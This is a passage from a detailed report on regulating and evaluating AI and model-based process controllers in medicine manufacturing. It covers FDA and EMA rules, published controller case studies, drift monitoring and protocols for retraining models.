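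EMA is still deciding what to require when safeguards fail. For its June 2026 *Good manufacturing practice* workshop, the agency asked experts how to ensure timely escalation when guardrails fail or detect uncertainty. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. The workshop concerned adaptive, probabilistic and generative models, but the question about escalation applies equally to a static controller.

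On a continuous line, the company can often remove the affected material and keep the rest. Q13 gives an example in which the drug feeder delivers too much or too little. Because the blender mixes powder that entered at slightly different times, a 20% error lasting less than 90 seconds leaves the blend within 90–110% of its target. The company in the example sets its limit for such errors at 80 seconds, so a 20% surge lasting 40 seconds needs no action, while one lasting 300 seconds triggers diversion.

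Several short surges can together push the drug concentration outside the range even though each one is acceptable. This calculation treats the blender as a single, perfectly mixed tank, which is simpler than a real one. To match the 90-second figure, powder must spend about 130 seconds in the tank on average. One 40-second surge then raises the drug concentration by about 5%. With 40-second gaps between surges, the increase reaches about 8% after the second surge and 10.5% after the fourth, which is outside the range. A controller that repeatedly adjusts a feeder could have the same effect, even if each adjustment is permitted. Q13 suggests that companies consider limiting how often disturbances may occur, and a limit on a controller's total movement over several minutes would serve the same purpose.

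The company also has to divert more material than it estimates is bad. In the simulated tablet line described earlier, affected tablets emerged 500 to 600 seconds after a pulse of extra drug. If the travel time is uncertain by 30 seconds either way, the company should divert all tablets that emerge 470 to 630 seconds after the pulse. At 30 kilograms an hour, this raises the loss from about 0.8 to 1.3 kilograms.

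Averages can hide the need to divert material. A 300-second surge of 20% changes the average feed rate over an eight-hour run by only about 0.2%. ICH therefore advises companies to average data over intervals that suit the speed of the process, not over the whole run. In an ordinary batch tank, the contents have mixed, so there is usually no separate portion to divert, and the quality unit has to hold the entire batch until it has investigated.

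### A record of each move

An investigator should be able to work out later why the setpoint rose from 64 to 66°C. The record needs the sensor readings, the model version, the original proposal of 67°C, the result of each check, the reduction to 66°C, and the temperature the tank actually reached. With a deterministic model, the investigator can enter the stored readings into the same version and should get 67°C again. If the result differs, someone may have changed the model or the record may be incomplete. The draft annex requires measures to detect unauthorised changes to a model. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* also includes a revised annex on computerised systems, which strengthens controls on audit trails and system security.

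In the United States, the rule on automated equipment for finished medicines dates from 1978 and does not mention AI. eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, as it stood in August 2026, allows manufacturers to use computers that perform their function satisfactorily. Manufacturers must routinely calibrate, inspect or check the computers under a written programme and keep records. They must also check the accuracy of inputs and outputs, as thoroughly and as often as the system's complexity and reliability require. By that standard, a new learned controller should get frequent checks, which the company could relax as evidence of its reliability builds up.

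Under the same rule, only authorised personnel may make changes to master production records, so whether a controller may adjust a setting depends on how the master record is worded. A controller that sets the temperature to 66°C departs from a record that specifies 64°C for six hours, but follows one that specifies a permitted region that includes 66°C and names the validated controller that selects the setting.

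Section 211.68 also covers certain operations that normally require one person to do the work and another to check it. Suitable automated equipment can replace the first person, provided a person checks that the equipment worked properly. These operations include the batch record entry that identifies who performed and checked each significant step. The rule doesn't require the person checking the equipment to approve each valve movement beforehand.

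### Can a model replace in-process testing?

The run-time checks above rely on independent measurements, which some companies would like to omit. The main US dispute is over section 211.110, which requires manufacturers of finished medicines to test or examine in-process material. In the January 2025 draft guidance discussed earlier, FDA rejected control strategies based solely on current process models. The draft does not apply to active ingredients, so it would not directly govern the hypothetical heating process.

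Under FDA's alternative, an instrument in the line can take the measurement, so the company does not have to remove a physical sample. In some cases the company can measure a substitute, such as the temperature of air leaving a dryer, which indicates how much moisture remains in the powder. On a continuous line, the quality unit can treat two or more connected steps as one phase and test the material after them, if it decides to do so before production starts. For example, a company could wait until the tablet press to check how well the powder has mixed, instead of checking at the blender outlet.

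In *Advanced manufacturing*, Eglovitch (2025) reports that the industry groups PhRMA, BIO and ISPE objected to FDA's position in April 2025. All three argued that process models alone can be sufficient to predict whether a batch is uniform. PhRMA said FDA's position contradicted ICH guidelines that credit process models with superior assurance of quality. BIO called for a case-by-case approach based on science and risk. ISPE wanted FDA to delete or substantially rewrite the passage, and warned that a strict exclusion could hold back new control strategies well beyond continuous manufacturing.

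The groups are right that a blanket rule does not account for differences in risk. A simple, well-understood mixing model for a high-dose tablet may need less support than a neural network for a low-dose one. But a better prediction does not address FDA's concern about powder building up undetected on the mixer walls. A company that wants to rely on the model alone would need to show that this has not happened, which would probably involve a measurement.

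The two sides may be closer than the comments suggest. FDA accepts that process monitoring, including of inputs and outputs, can be used alongside a model. A model like Merck's already includes some monitoring because it predicts drug concentration from live upstream data. It is less clear whether feeder data alone would satisfy FDA, because they would look normal even if powder were sticking to the mixer downstream.

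FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in February 2026 and does not appear to have finalized it since. In the draft, FDA invites companies with alternative strategies to contact its specialist technology teams early in development. For a controller that executes its own adjustments, the safer plan is to include an independent measurement from the start and ask FDA later whether the evidence justifies removing it.

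## What automated adjustment has achieved in practice

Simple automatic adjustment is already common in medicine factories. For example, tablet presses often adjust automatically in response to tablet weight, according to *Adaptive Closed-Loop Control System for the Optimization of Tablet Manufacturing Processes*. Published evidence on controllers that use a process model to choose settings is much more limited and comes mostly from laboratories and simulations.

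| Process | Model | Role | Setting | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granulator and dryer for tablets | Hybrid of physics and plant data | Executes | Commercial | Baseline batches under a fixed recipe |
| Glucose level in two cell cultures | Learned from spectra | Executes | Development | Manual feeding in large doses |
| Daily glucose feed in a cell culture | Hybrid of mass balance and linear regression | Closer to recommending | Development | One manually fed bioreactor and past batches |
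| Continuous tablet line | Learned (neural network) | Executes | Simulated | Standard feedback controller |
| Design of a drug process | Language models running a simulator | Recommends | Simulated | Language models without the simulator |
| Two-heater rig and a greenhouse | Language models | Executes | Laboratory, outside medicines | Other versions of the same system |
| Distillation column | Learned (reinforcement learning) | Executes | Commercial, outside medicines | Manual control |

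### A commercial granulator and dryer

The best-documented commercial case is a Pfizer tablet process, described in American Pharmaceutical Review's *GMP Implementation of Advanced Process Control in Tablet Manufacturing*. Pfizer needed to make more of a high-volume product, but the product's granules flowed and compressed too poorly for the tablet press to run consistently at full speed. The company traced the problem to two earlier steps, one in which a granulator mixes powder with liquid to form damp granules and the next in which a fluid bed dryer blows warm air through them.

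In the granulator, Pfizer's controller adjusts the speed of the mixing blade so that the torque on its shaft follows a planned curve. In the dryer, it repeatedly estimates the remaining moisture and looks up the corresponding air flow and temperature in a table that Pfizer calculated in advance. This should make the dryer controller easier to test than a program that optimises settings during a batch, because engineers can inspect every table entry beforehand.

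The moisture estimate can come from a near-infrared probe or from a soft sensor that combines mass and energy balances with plant data. The software uses whichever estimate seems more reliable at the time. Pfizer developed both because it did not know which would work better, and the probe tended to get dirty despite automatic cleaning. If the controller has a critical failure, the equipment returns to the fixed recipe.

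Drying time fell by 24% compared with baseline batches, and tablet weight and hardness varied less. The press ran at top speed for every batch made with the new controller, which it had often not done before. For what is probably the same system, O’Connor and colleagues report 20% shorter drying cycles, 50% less variability in tablet weight and 30% less in hardness. Their figures come from a white paper by Huang and colleagues, *AIChE PD2M Advanced Process Control workshop* (2021), which summarises a 2019 meeting of about 50 people from companies, regulators and universities. Neither set of figures appears to come from a controlled trial, and the Pfizer article does not say how many batches the company compared.

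The controller could have shortened the drying time because it leaves the granules with a more consistent moisture level, closer to the upper limit, and wetter granules need less drying. But Pfizer also optimised the settings before production, which can bring large gains even if the settings stay fixed during a batch. O'Connor and colleagues describe a freeze-drying process where a company used a model to choose a better fixed cycle, confirmed it in one trial run, and cut drying from 80 to 42 hours. Pfizer would have to compare its controller with an equally well optimised fixed recipe to learn how much the controller adds.

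The case is still good evidence that a hybrid model can safely adjust a commercial medicine process, at least when the model has two sources for its key measurement and a recipe to fall back on. It is less informative about the regulatory route, because the article does not mention a design space or describe what Pfizer filed.

### Glucose control in cell cultures

*An assessment of the impact of Raman based glucose feedback control* (Gibbons et al., 2023) reports tests of automatic feeding on two hamster cell lines in development bioreactors. A statistical model converted Raman spectra into glucose readings, and the control system used these to feed the cells. The comparison cultures received glucose manually in large single doses.

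For the second cell line, automatic control increased the titre (the concentration of product in the culture) by 25%, and more of the cells stayed alive. For the first line, the abstract reports no gain in titre but gives reductions of 43.4% and 57.9% in glycation, in which sugar attaches to the product. The 25% figure that O'Connor and colleagues repeat therefore comes from one of two cell lines.

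The experiment also does not show how much of the benefit came from feedback. Gibbons and colleagues compared manual dosing with an automatic system that both measured glucose continuously and replaced large doses with controlled delivery. In the earlier hypothetical culture, the cells use 3.6 grams of glucose per litre a day, so a single daily dose would have to raise the concentration by almost the full width of the approved range of 2 to 6 grams per litre. A pump running at a constant rate would avoid most of that swing without a spectrometer or a model.

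*Advanced glucose control strategies leveraging Raman spectroscopy* reports a similar experiment on a cell line that had done badly under manual control, with low viability and high glycation. One of the automatic strategies improved the line enough to make it a competitive candidate for production. The paper attributes the improvement to the control and feeding strategy, and suggests that companies could use the method to keep cell lines they might otherwise reject. Because a poorly performing line has more room to improve, a company should not expect the same gain in a process that already works well.

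### A predictive controller in one bioreactor

Amgen used a process model to decide how much glucose to feed. In *Model Predictive Controller Design For Bioprocesses Based On Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), Rashedi, Khodabandehlou and colleagues started with data from 35 batches in two- and three-litre bioreactors, measured once a day for 12 days. This gave them about 420 daily records, which is plenty for fitting a simple formula but few for training a neural network.

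Their simple model predicts tomorrow's value of each variable, such as cell density or lactate, from today's value and today's glucose level:

tomorrow's value = a × today's value + b × today's glucose + c

The researchers estimated a, b and c separately for each variable, and used a mass balance to link the glucose level to the amount fed. They also trained a two-layer neural network on the last three days of data. Its typical prediction errors were 31% to 116% larger than the linear model's, depending on the variable, so they chose the linear model for the controller. They expected the network to improve with more data.

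The test results may overstate both models' performance. The researchers pooled the records from all the batches before using 80% for training and the rest for testing, so a model could be tested on a batch that had also supplied some of its training data. Testing on entirely separate batches would have better indicated how the models would perform on a new batch.

The researchers then ran two bioreactors, one fed according to the controller's daily recommendations and the other by laboratory staff using their usual rules. The researchers reduced any recommended feed that would have raised glucose above the upper limit. It is unclear from the paper whether a person approved each feed, but the setup it describes is closer to recommending changes than to executing them.

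The controller's bioreactor produced 2% more protein than the average of past experiments, and the manual one produced 0.7% more, a difference of about 1.3 percentage points. If protein output normally varied between batches by 5%, a difference at least this large in the controller's favour would occur by chance about 43% of the time. With that much variation, Amgen would need about 100 batches under each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2%.

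The researchers had set the controller to maximise the number of living cells, but the manual bioreactor had more living cells for most of the run. The controller's cells received about 35% more glucose, and the gain apparently came from each cell making more protein. The team later discovered that a preparation error had given the controller's bioreactor about 2% less of the other nutrients. Rashedi and colleagues believe it would have done better with the full amount. They may be right, but with only one bioreactor for each method, nobody can separate the effect of the error from that of the controller.

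The protein from the controller's bioreactor was also purer. Combining yield and purity, the researchers estimated that the method could cut costs by 5%, or save one batch in every 20. O'Connor and colleagues repeat the 5% figure without mentioning that it comes from a single pair of bioreactors. In a follow-up paper, *Machine learning‐based model predictive controller design for cell culture processes* (2023), Rashedi, Rafiei and colleagues tested controllers based on linear, neural network and Gaussian process models in several real-time experiments. (Gaussian process models also estimate the uncertainty in their predictions.) These experiments are a better basis for judging the method than the original pair of bioreactors, but they are still too few to measure a gain of one or two per cent.

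### FDA's neural-network controller

FDA researchers have built an AI controller, partly to help the agency's reviewers assess controllers that companies may submit. Zhao, Tian and colleagues describe an early version in *Development of an Artificial Intelligence Based Predictive Controller*. They built a digital twin of a continuous line to calculate how a change in the drug concentration entering the line spreads out before it reaches the outlet. They then used data from the twin to train a neural network to predict the outlet concentration.

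The controller works like the predictive controllers described earlier, with the neural network as its process model. The researchers compared it with a PID controller, the standard industrial feedback controller. They tested changes of 20% and 50% in the target concentration and, separately, disturbances of the same sizes.

Zhao, Tian and colleagues measured how far the concentration overshot a new target, how quickly it rose, and how long it took to settle within 2% of the target. For disturbances, they measured the largest deviation and the recovery time. The journal version is *Advanced control of continuous pharmaceutical manufacturing processes* (2026). According to European Pharmaceutical Review's *AI framework could enhance continuous manufacturing, say FDA researchers*, the neural-network controller did not overshoot, kept deviations after disturbances to 1.6% or less, and outperformed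 the PID controller.

These results are good, but they come from a simulated and simplified line. The network controlled the same digital twin it had learned from, so the tests could not reveal errors in the twin. The comparison also depends on how well the researchers tuned the PID controller. A stronger test would run both controllers on a real line, each tuned by people trying to get the best performance from it.

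Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that whether the controller can work in real time still needs to be assessed, and that the industry has no standard way to verify and validate neural networks. Their poster carries a disclaimer that it does not represent FDA's views or policies, so a company could not cite the controller as evidence that FDA accepts neural networks for executing adjustments.

### Reinforcement learning and language models

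In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually learns to choose actions that score well. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes this approach as attractive for batch processes because some versions learn only through interaction and don't need a process model, which can be slow and expensive to build. But learning this way on real batches can spoil some of them, and a company that makes five batches a year cannot accept that loss.

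The survey covers two ways to reduce the need for live experiments. In one study, researchers derived a crystallisation policy from an existing predictive controller, so the program started by copying that controller instead of experimenting. The other method, Gaussian process Q-learning, is meant for processes where each new piece of data is expensive. No published trial appears to have used reinforcement learning to adjust a commercial medicine process, so estimates of its value there still rest on simulations and evidence from other industries.

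Researchers have tested language models as advisers in pharmaceutical process design. In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) gave a group of language-model agents access to detailed simulations used in that field. An engineer supplies a question and starting conditions. The agents then design experiments, run them in the simulator, compare the results and recommend process parameters.

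Xia and colleagues found that agents using a simulator gave more specific and useful recommendations than language models reasoning without one. Language models without a simulator are a fairly weak baseline, so a company would also want to know whether the agents do better than an experienced engineer or an ordinary optimiser using the same simulator. Advising on process design is a sensible early use for these agents because an engineer has time to check their recommendations in the laboratory.

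Researchers have let language models control physical equipment outside medicine manufacturing. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) tested them on a small laboratory rig with two heaters. The models had to hold the average temperature at a target while one heater was constantly cooled. An OpenAI model in the cloud sent the power commands to the real rig, and the researchers also tested cloud and local models on a digital twin.

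Average temperature would be a poor target for many drug processes. Suppose half the liquid in the heated tank from the start of this report were at 55°C and half at 65°C. The average would be on target at 60°C, but the side reaction that forms the impurity would run about 21% faster than if all the liquid were at 60°C. A factory using a cloud model would also have to plan for a lost connection.

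*Large Language Models for Control* (2025) compared three versions of a language-model controller in a physical greenhouse: one with only a written prompt, one that could also query a database, and one with access to predictions. The hypothesis was that such systems could reduce the expertise needed to build and maintain controllers. That would help a small manufacturer, but its staff also need expertise to notice when a controller is wrong. The greenhouse experiment did not involve a product with quality limits comparable to those of a medicine.

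### A long run at a chemical plant

The longest well-known run of a learned controller was at a Japanese chemical plant owned by ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa developed the controller using reinforcement learning, and it operated a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. European Rubber Journal's *ENEOS Materials* reports an initial field test of 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022. The controller then ran the column for almost a year before ENEOS formally adopted it (Yokogawa, 2023).

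Yokogawa said the controller had eliminated off-specification product and cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. Yokogawa later reported in *"A world's first" is now routine* that the controller was still in use and operated two valves, and that the company had modified the model using data on how the controller had behaved.

This is evidence that a learned controller can execute adjustments on industrial equipment for a long time. The main weakness is that the 40% saving is relative to staff controlling the column by hand, so it does not show that reinforcement learning is better than a conventional predictive controller, which might have achieved much of the same gain. The figures also come from the company that sells the system, although the plant's decision to keep using it suggests that the benefit was substantial.

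The result transfers only partly to medicines. A distillation column that runs all year produces far more data than a few batches of a medicine. If operators can reliably measure the product's composition, they can tell whether the controller is working. An antibody may have quality attributes that routine tests miss, so a long run without a failed batch would be weaker evidence that the controller is working.

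### Fifteen approved applications

FDA's experience with process models extends beyond the published trials. The count given earlier, of at least 15 approvals for eight companies between 2012 and 2025, comes from a review that Adam Fisher and FDA colleagues published in the International Journal of Pharmaceutics in July 2026. Eglovitch reports that 11 of the approvals involved continuous manufacturing and four involved batch processes. The products included small molecules, peptides, antibodies and an inhaled medicine.

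Many process models on continuous lines, such as Merck's, track material so that the line can divert tablets affected by a disturbance. This diversion can be automatic, but it does not change the process settings.

Other models measure or monitor the process. O'Connor and colleagues describe a soft sensor that estimates drug concentration on a commercial tablet line with an error below 1.5% when the line is running steadily. On another continuous line, statistical models detected problems such as prolonged feeding errors and blocked filters, and the company used this information to correct the process in real time. Good monitoring may prevent more bad tablets than a sophisticated controller, but it is not evidence that software can choose the correction.

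Of the examples Eglovitch gives from the review, the closest to automated adjustment is a biosimilar antibody, a close copy of an existing antibody medicine. Its application included statistical models for reading Raman spectra from the bioreactor and for controlling the feed. This suggests that FDA will approve a process whose feeding depends on a learned model, but Eglovitch does not say whether the model changed the feed by itself or what other checks the company kept. This approval may be a precedent for a fairly simple learned model, but the 15 approvals cannot all be counted as precedents for AI that executes adjustments. None of the examples Eglovitch describes involves a neural network choosing setpoints.

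The review provides some evidence that modelling does not delay approval. FDA approved 12 of the 15 applications before its target date, by an average of 20.3 days, and the other three were late for reasons unrelated to modelling. However, the review covers only approvals. It does not show how many companies dropped a model after FDA's questions, or whether the applicants were unusually capable and would have had quick approvals anyway.

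Ajaz Hussain, a former FDA official and now an independent expert, welcomed the review because FDA had not shared this experience before. He said the value of models was "no longer theoretical", but that 15 applications in 13 years was "still an outlier". He wants more effort to bring these methods to generic medicines, partly because they could help the United States make more of its own.

Continuous manufacturing is spreading faster. FDA counted eight solid oral products made this way in April 2023, and by May 2026 it had approved 17 medicines of all kinds, according to *FDA official: 17 drugs approved using continuous manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026). The agency had also accepted 191 applications into its Emerging Technology Program, which gives companies early advice on new methods. Of these, 72 were for continuous manufacturing. Fisher's other categories, such as new equipment, analytical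 methods and sterile production, bring the total to 167. None of the categories was specifically for AI or process control, though some controllers may have entered the programme as part of a continuous line.

The review may undercount models, because companies can manage some in their quality systems without describing them in an application. Hussain's reading still seems right for models important enough to be described in one. Regulation is one likely reason. *Bridging data and theory*, a review of hybrid models for crystallisation, reports that regulators mostly decide case by case whether to accept models outside established measurement uses, and that there is little agreement on how to validate complex models.

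Companies also have problems that regulators can't fix and that would make an AI controller hard to install even if FDA approved it immediately. *Industry-defined opportunities for advancing big data capabilities in biopharmaceutical manufacturing* (Hart, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with more than 130 people from industry, universities and government. It describes data scattered across departments in incompatible formats, and extra work and cost whenever a company wants to build a model into its control software. It may take years before an algorithm can run on production data.

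### What companies do not publish

The published cases are probably more favourable than the full record, because companies have little reason to describe a controller they abandoned and suppliers have a strong reason to publicise one that worked. Small trials make this bias worse. Suppose 20 companies each test a controller that has no effect, comparing a single batch with one ordinary batch, and that yield varies between batches with a standard deviation of 5%. About ten companies will see a gain by chance, and if only those ten publish, the published gains will average about 5.6%.

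Manufacturers may also keep successes secret, since a company that has cut its drying time by a quarter may prefer not to tell its competitors how. Amgen disguised the scale of its graphs for proprietary reasons, although it published a small gain and an embarrassing mistake with the nutrients. There could therefore be more working controllers than have been reported, even if their average benefit is lower than reported.

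Published studies are also hard to combine. *Emerging Technologies in Granulation* notes that many remain at laboratory scale and that differences in equipment, operating ranges and measures of success make it difficult to generalise from them. The cases here have the same problem, since Pfizer reported drying time, Amgen protein yield and Yokogawa steam, each against a different kind of baseline.

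The most serious gap in the evidence is how often automated adjustment fails in use. The Pfizer article explains that the equipment can return to its fixed recipe, but not how often it has done so. None of the cases gives a rate of harmful adjustments, or has enough data to detect a rare problem by comparing the number of bad batches before and after automated adjustment was introduced. Even 50 consecutive good batches would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%.

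A manufacturer could fill much of this gap from records it already has to keep. It could report every batch made since it switched the controller on, including rejected ones, and how long the controller was active, how often a safeguard blocked it and how often staff took over. For a fairer comparison, it could randomly assign batches to the controller or to a well-optimised fixed recipe. Companies may not want to publish these figures, but regulators could ask for them in applications and combine the results without naming the products.

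## Retraining, continuous learning and generative models

A controller that works well when installed may become less accurate as raw materials, instruments and equipment change. The company can periodically retrain the controller's model on newer data, or use an adaptive model that keeps learning during production. Either way, the model in use is no longer the one the company originally tested, so the company has to decide how much of its earlier evidence still applies.

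### Changes to the process and changes to the model

Design space rules concern the process. The software that chooses the settings can change separately, as the table shows.

| Event | Does the process change? | Does the model change? |
|---|---|---|
| The controller raises the temperature from 64 to 66°C | It moves within the design space | No |
| The company retrains the model but keeps the same limits | Only if the new version chooses different settings | Yes |
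| A supplier alters the starting material | Yes | No, but its predictions may now be wrong |
| The company uses a retrained model to justify a larger design space | Yes, and the company must file the new boundary | Yes |
| An adaptive model revises itself after every batch | Possibly, with every batch | Yes, with every batch |

ICH's no-filing rule clearly covers the move from 64 to 66°C, but it does not settle whether the company can replace the model that selected that move. A retrained model might keep the process at 64°C for the next hundred batches or start running every batch at 68°C. The design space permits both, so the company could not detect a change in the model by controlling the process alone.

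The two kinds of change need a common procedure because the staff who approve a supplier's new material may not know that a model was trained on data from the old one.

### How a model goes out of date

Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions move away from those in the training data. To detect it, the draft AI annex published by PIC/S requires regular monitoring of the model's performance (clause 10.3) and of its input data, with defined measures of drift (clause 10.4).

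A company needs to monitor both the model's inputs and its prediction errors because either check can miss a problem. Suppose the starting material contains the untested residue that doubles the coefficient in the impurity formula. None of the instruments measures the residue, so the inputs look normal, but at 64°C for six hours the model predicts 0.16% impurity and the laboratory finds about 0.23%. Input monitoring is more useful when laboratory results take days, since it can show immediately that a batch is unlike anything in the training data.

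Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Suppose the true coefficient rises from 0.008 to 0.010, and individual results still vary by 0.03 percentage points. The company raises an alarm when the average prediction error exceeds three times its standard error. The table shows how many results the company would need for a 90% chance of detecting the change.

| Where the company looks | Average prediction error | Results needed |
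|---|---|---|
| Production at 64°C for 6 hours | 0.016 points | About 65 |
| Production on the 18.8 boundary | 0.038 points | About 12 |
| Laboratory test at 70°C for 8 hours | 0.080 points | 3 |

At the usual target, a company that makes five batches a year would take 13 years to find the problem. At the boundary it would find it sooner, but about four of the 12 batches made in the meantime would fail. It would be better to heat a small sample of each new delivery in the laboratory under harsh conditions, which make the extra impurity easy to see. This test would reveal a change in the material, but not a change in the production tank, such as uneven heating.

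In its comments on the draft, ISPE (2025) proposed merging the two monitoring clauses so that performance monitoring would be continual but companies would monitor inputs only "where appropriate". Input monitoring should stay compulsory for a controller that acts every few minutes but gets its laboratory results the next morning, although ISPE's wording may suit a model whose errors show up at once.

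### What to retest

Under clause 10.1 of the draft, the company has to put the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control before using the model in production. It must document any later change to these, including changes to physical objects that the model uses as input, and evaluate whether the model needs retesting. It must fully justify any decision not to retest.

ISPE wanted this detail removed, arguing that the annex should state what regulators expect and let companies decide how to meet it. That approach is sensible for software tools that change quickly, but the duty to consider a retest is worth keeping. The deviation classifier described in Pharmaceutical Online failed after the company started using it at a packaging site, even though the model had not changed. A required evaluation at that point might have exposed the gap in its training data.

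The amount of retesting should depend on the change. If the company replaces a spectrometer probe, comparing readings of the same samples from the old and new probes may be enough. Retraining needs more testing because it can alter the model's behaviour anywhere in its range. Once the company uses the batches that tested version 1 to train version 2, it also needs new test batches, because the old ones can no longer provide an independent test.

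If the model only recommends changes, the people who review its recommendations may need a new assessment too. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that a company should qualify a reviewer for a particular system, version and use, and reassess the reviewer when any of these changes. An operator who has learned that version 3 responds too strongly to a dirty probe may be slow to notice that version 4 fails to respond to a real fall in glucose. A short simulator session with planted errors would be reasonable after a substantial update, but repeating the whole assessment after every minor one would be excessive.

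### When retraining must be reported

Q8 allows manufacturers to maintain a design space model within the quality system, which may cover routine retraining if the design space stays the same. Retraining is more likely to require a filing if the application describes the model in detail or treats it as an established condition.

FDA's 2023 discussion paper lists the agency's 2021 guidance on near-infrared analytical procedures as possibly relevant to continuously learning models. Near-infrared measurement is a useful precedent for regulating retrained controllers because, like the Raman glucose reading, it depends on a model trained on samples of known composition. When a new material or an ageing lamp changes the spectra, the company may have to refit that model. IFPMA also regards drift as a familiar problem of trained models and points to existing guidelines on process analytical technology.

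FDA has not set reporting categories specifically for models that choose process settings. The table is an inference from FDA's general rule, which bases the category on a change's potential to harm the product.

| Update | Why the risk differs | Plausible US treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Refit with more batches from the same conditions | The model does the same job with slightly different parameters | Quality system or annual report |
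| Add data from a new supplier or site | The model will work in conditions it has not previously met | CBE-30 or CBE-0 supplement |
| Replace a regression formula with a neural network | Errors may appear in different places from before | CBE-30 or prior approval supplement |
| Stop an in-process test because the new model seems accurate enough | A wrong prediction becomes less likely to be caught | Prior approval supplement |

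An update to a model that controls a dryer can deserve a higher category than an equally large update to a near-infrared model that only measures tablets. A slight error in the updated controller changes the tablets themselves, whereas a slight error in the updated measurement model leaves them unchanged, and the company can measure them again.

Small model updates can add up to a large change, so the company should compare each new version with the originally approved one as well as with its immediate predecessor.

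### Approving retraining in advance

A change management protocol lets a company agree the rules for a future change with the regulator before making it. The company submits a plan covering the tests, the acceptance criteria and how it will report the result. After the regulator approves the plan, the company carries out the tests. If the results meet the criteria, it can make the change using the agreed reporting category, which is usually lower than the one the change would otherwise need.

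IFPMA suggests that such protocols, with preset performance criteria for the updated algorithm, may become the way to regulate models that learn. In Europe, the recent revision of the Variations Regulation gave these protocols a firmer legal footing. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA working group of GMP inspectors, said that a new Article 6a provides a legal basis for both the protocols and design spaces (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

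For the invented heating process, a protocol for retraining the impurity model might look like this:

| Element | What the company and regulator agree |
|---|---|
| Scope | Only the model's parameters change; its inputs, structure, design space and safety limits stay the same |
| Trigger | The average prediction error over 12 batches exceeds 0.026 points, or the starting material changes |
| Data | All batches since the last training, with ten whole batches set aside for testing before training starts |
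| Tests | Predictions for the ten batches, simulated disturbances, and five production batches in which the new version runs without acting |
| Acceptance limits | Average error on the ten batches within 0.02 points of zero; no simulated batch leaves the design space |
| Rollback | Stop using the new version if two of its first ten batches exceed the predicted impurity by more than 0.06 points |
| Reporting | Annual report if the model passes; otherwise the company keeps it out of use or files the change in the usual way |

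The regulator should ask which model errors these limits would detect. With ten test batches, a model with no systematic error has about a 96% chance of passing the limit of 0.02 points, while one that underestimates impurity by 0.04 points has about a 2% chance. But a model that underestimates it by 0.02 points passes half the time, and on the 18.8 boundary an error of that size raises the failure rate from 5% to 16%. The company could keep the controller further from the boundary, or set aside 40 test batches and halve the limit.

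The rollback rule is also a compromise. It would wrongly reject a good model about 2% of the time and catch a model that underestimates impurity by 0.06 points about 99% of the time. The choice of fallback matters just as much. If the company retrained the model because the old version had drifted, reinstalling that version would bring back the original error. A fixed setting of 64°C for six hours would be safer while staff investigate.

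When the starting material changes, batches made from the old material provide little information about the new one, so the training and test data must both include batches made from the new material. The company therefore needs conservative settings to use while it collects those data.

A protocol like this can provide much of the benefit of continuous learning without changing the model while it is in use. A copy of the model learns in the background, and the company periodically freezes the copy, tests it and installs it if it passes. How well this works depends on production volume. Ten test batches take less than three weeks at a plant that makes 200 batches a year, but two years at one that makes five, and by then the process may have changed again.

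### Change plans for medical devices

US law already allows something similar for medical devices. Since December 2022, FDA has had explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those modifications without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices allows a plan to include updates that the software makes automatically.

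The structure is similar to that of the retraining protocol above, and a medicine maker could reuse much of it. The testing is harder to transfer. A company can test retrained X-ray software on stored images with known diagnoses, but records of past batches are a poor test of a retrained controller. The medicine maker may also have to show that the product is still comparable, particularly if it is biological.

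The device law doesn't apply to software that only runs a medicine factory, so a manufacturer would have to use the drug rules, where FDA calls a change management protocol a comparability protocol. The device example shows that FDA can approve a learning procedure in advance without reviewing every resulting version, but not that the agency would accept the same freedom for a controller whose mistakes end up in a batch of medicine.

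### FDA's questions about continuous learning

In its discussion paper, FDA devoted one of five areas of concern to AI systems that learn continuously. Besides raising problems with established conditions and product comparability, FDA recognised that companies may need to know how it would verify their strategy for maintaining a model, and how inspectors would examine a control model that constantly updates. It also asked the public what companies commonly do to validate and maintain self-learning models, and what it would take to establish best practices.

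An adaptive model is hard to inspect because it keeps changing. If it updates after every batch and the factory makes 200 batches a year, an inspector who arrives after a year finds version 201. To investigate a batch made in March, the inspector needs the version that was running then and the data it had learned from by that point. A company could store all of this, but it would also have to show why each version was fit for use.

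FDA expected some of this work to happen outside the factory. Time-critical control software might stay near the equipment while model updates run in the cloud, possibly on a third party's system. The agency noted that manufacturers' existing agreements with these third parties may not cover the risks of AI, which could make it difficult during an inspection to ensure that the third party updates the software safely. It also noted that a company adapting a model from one product for another may need to know how much of the earlier development and validation counts.

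FDA has answered only some of these questions. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI and regulatory decisions, it expects companies to maintain a model over its life according to its risk, with performance measures, a monitoring schedule and triggers for retesting. FDA recognises in the draft that some models can change without human intervention, but it leaves the reporting of changes largely to existing rules. FDA and EMA published joint principles for good AI practice in January 2026, but IFPMA notes that these do not specifically address manufacturing. FDA does not appear to have explained how it would inspect a controller that learns during production, or when such learning would count as a reportable change.

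### What Europe's draft excludes

Under Europe's draft annex, dynamic models, which continuously and automatically learn during use, "should not be used in critical GMP applications." The same applies to probabilistic models, which may give different outputs for identical inputs, and to generative AI and large language models. An application is critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

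In non-critical applications, companies may use generative AI if qualified and trained staff are responsible for checking that its outputs suit the purpose. A language model could therefore help write a training document. It could not choose a reaction temperature, and on a literal reading it could not recommend one either, because the draft excludes generative AI from critical applications and makes no exception for cases where a person approves the output.

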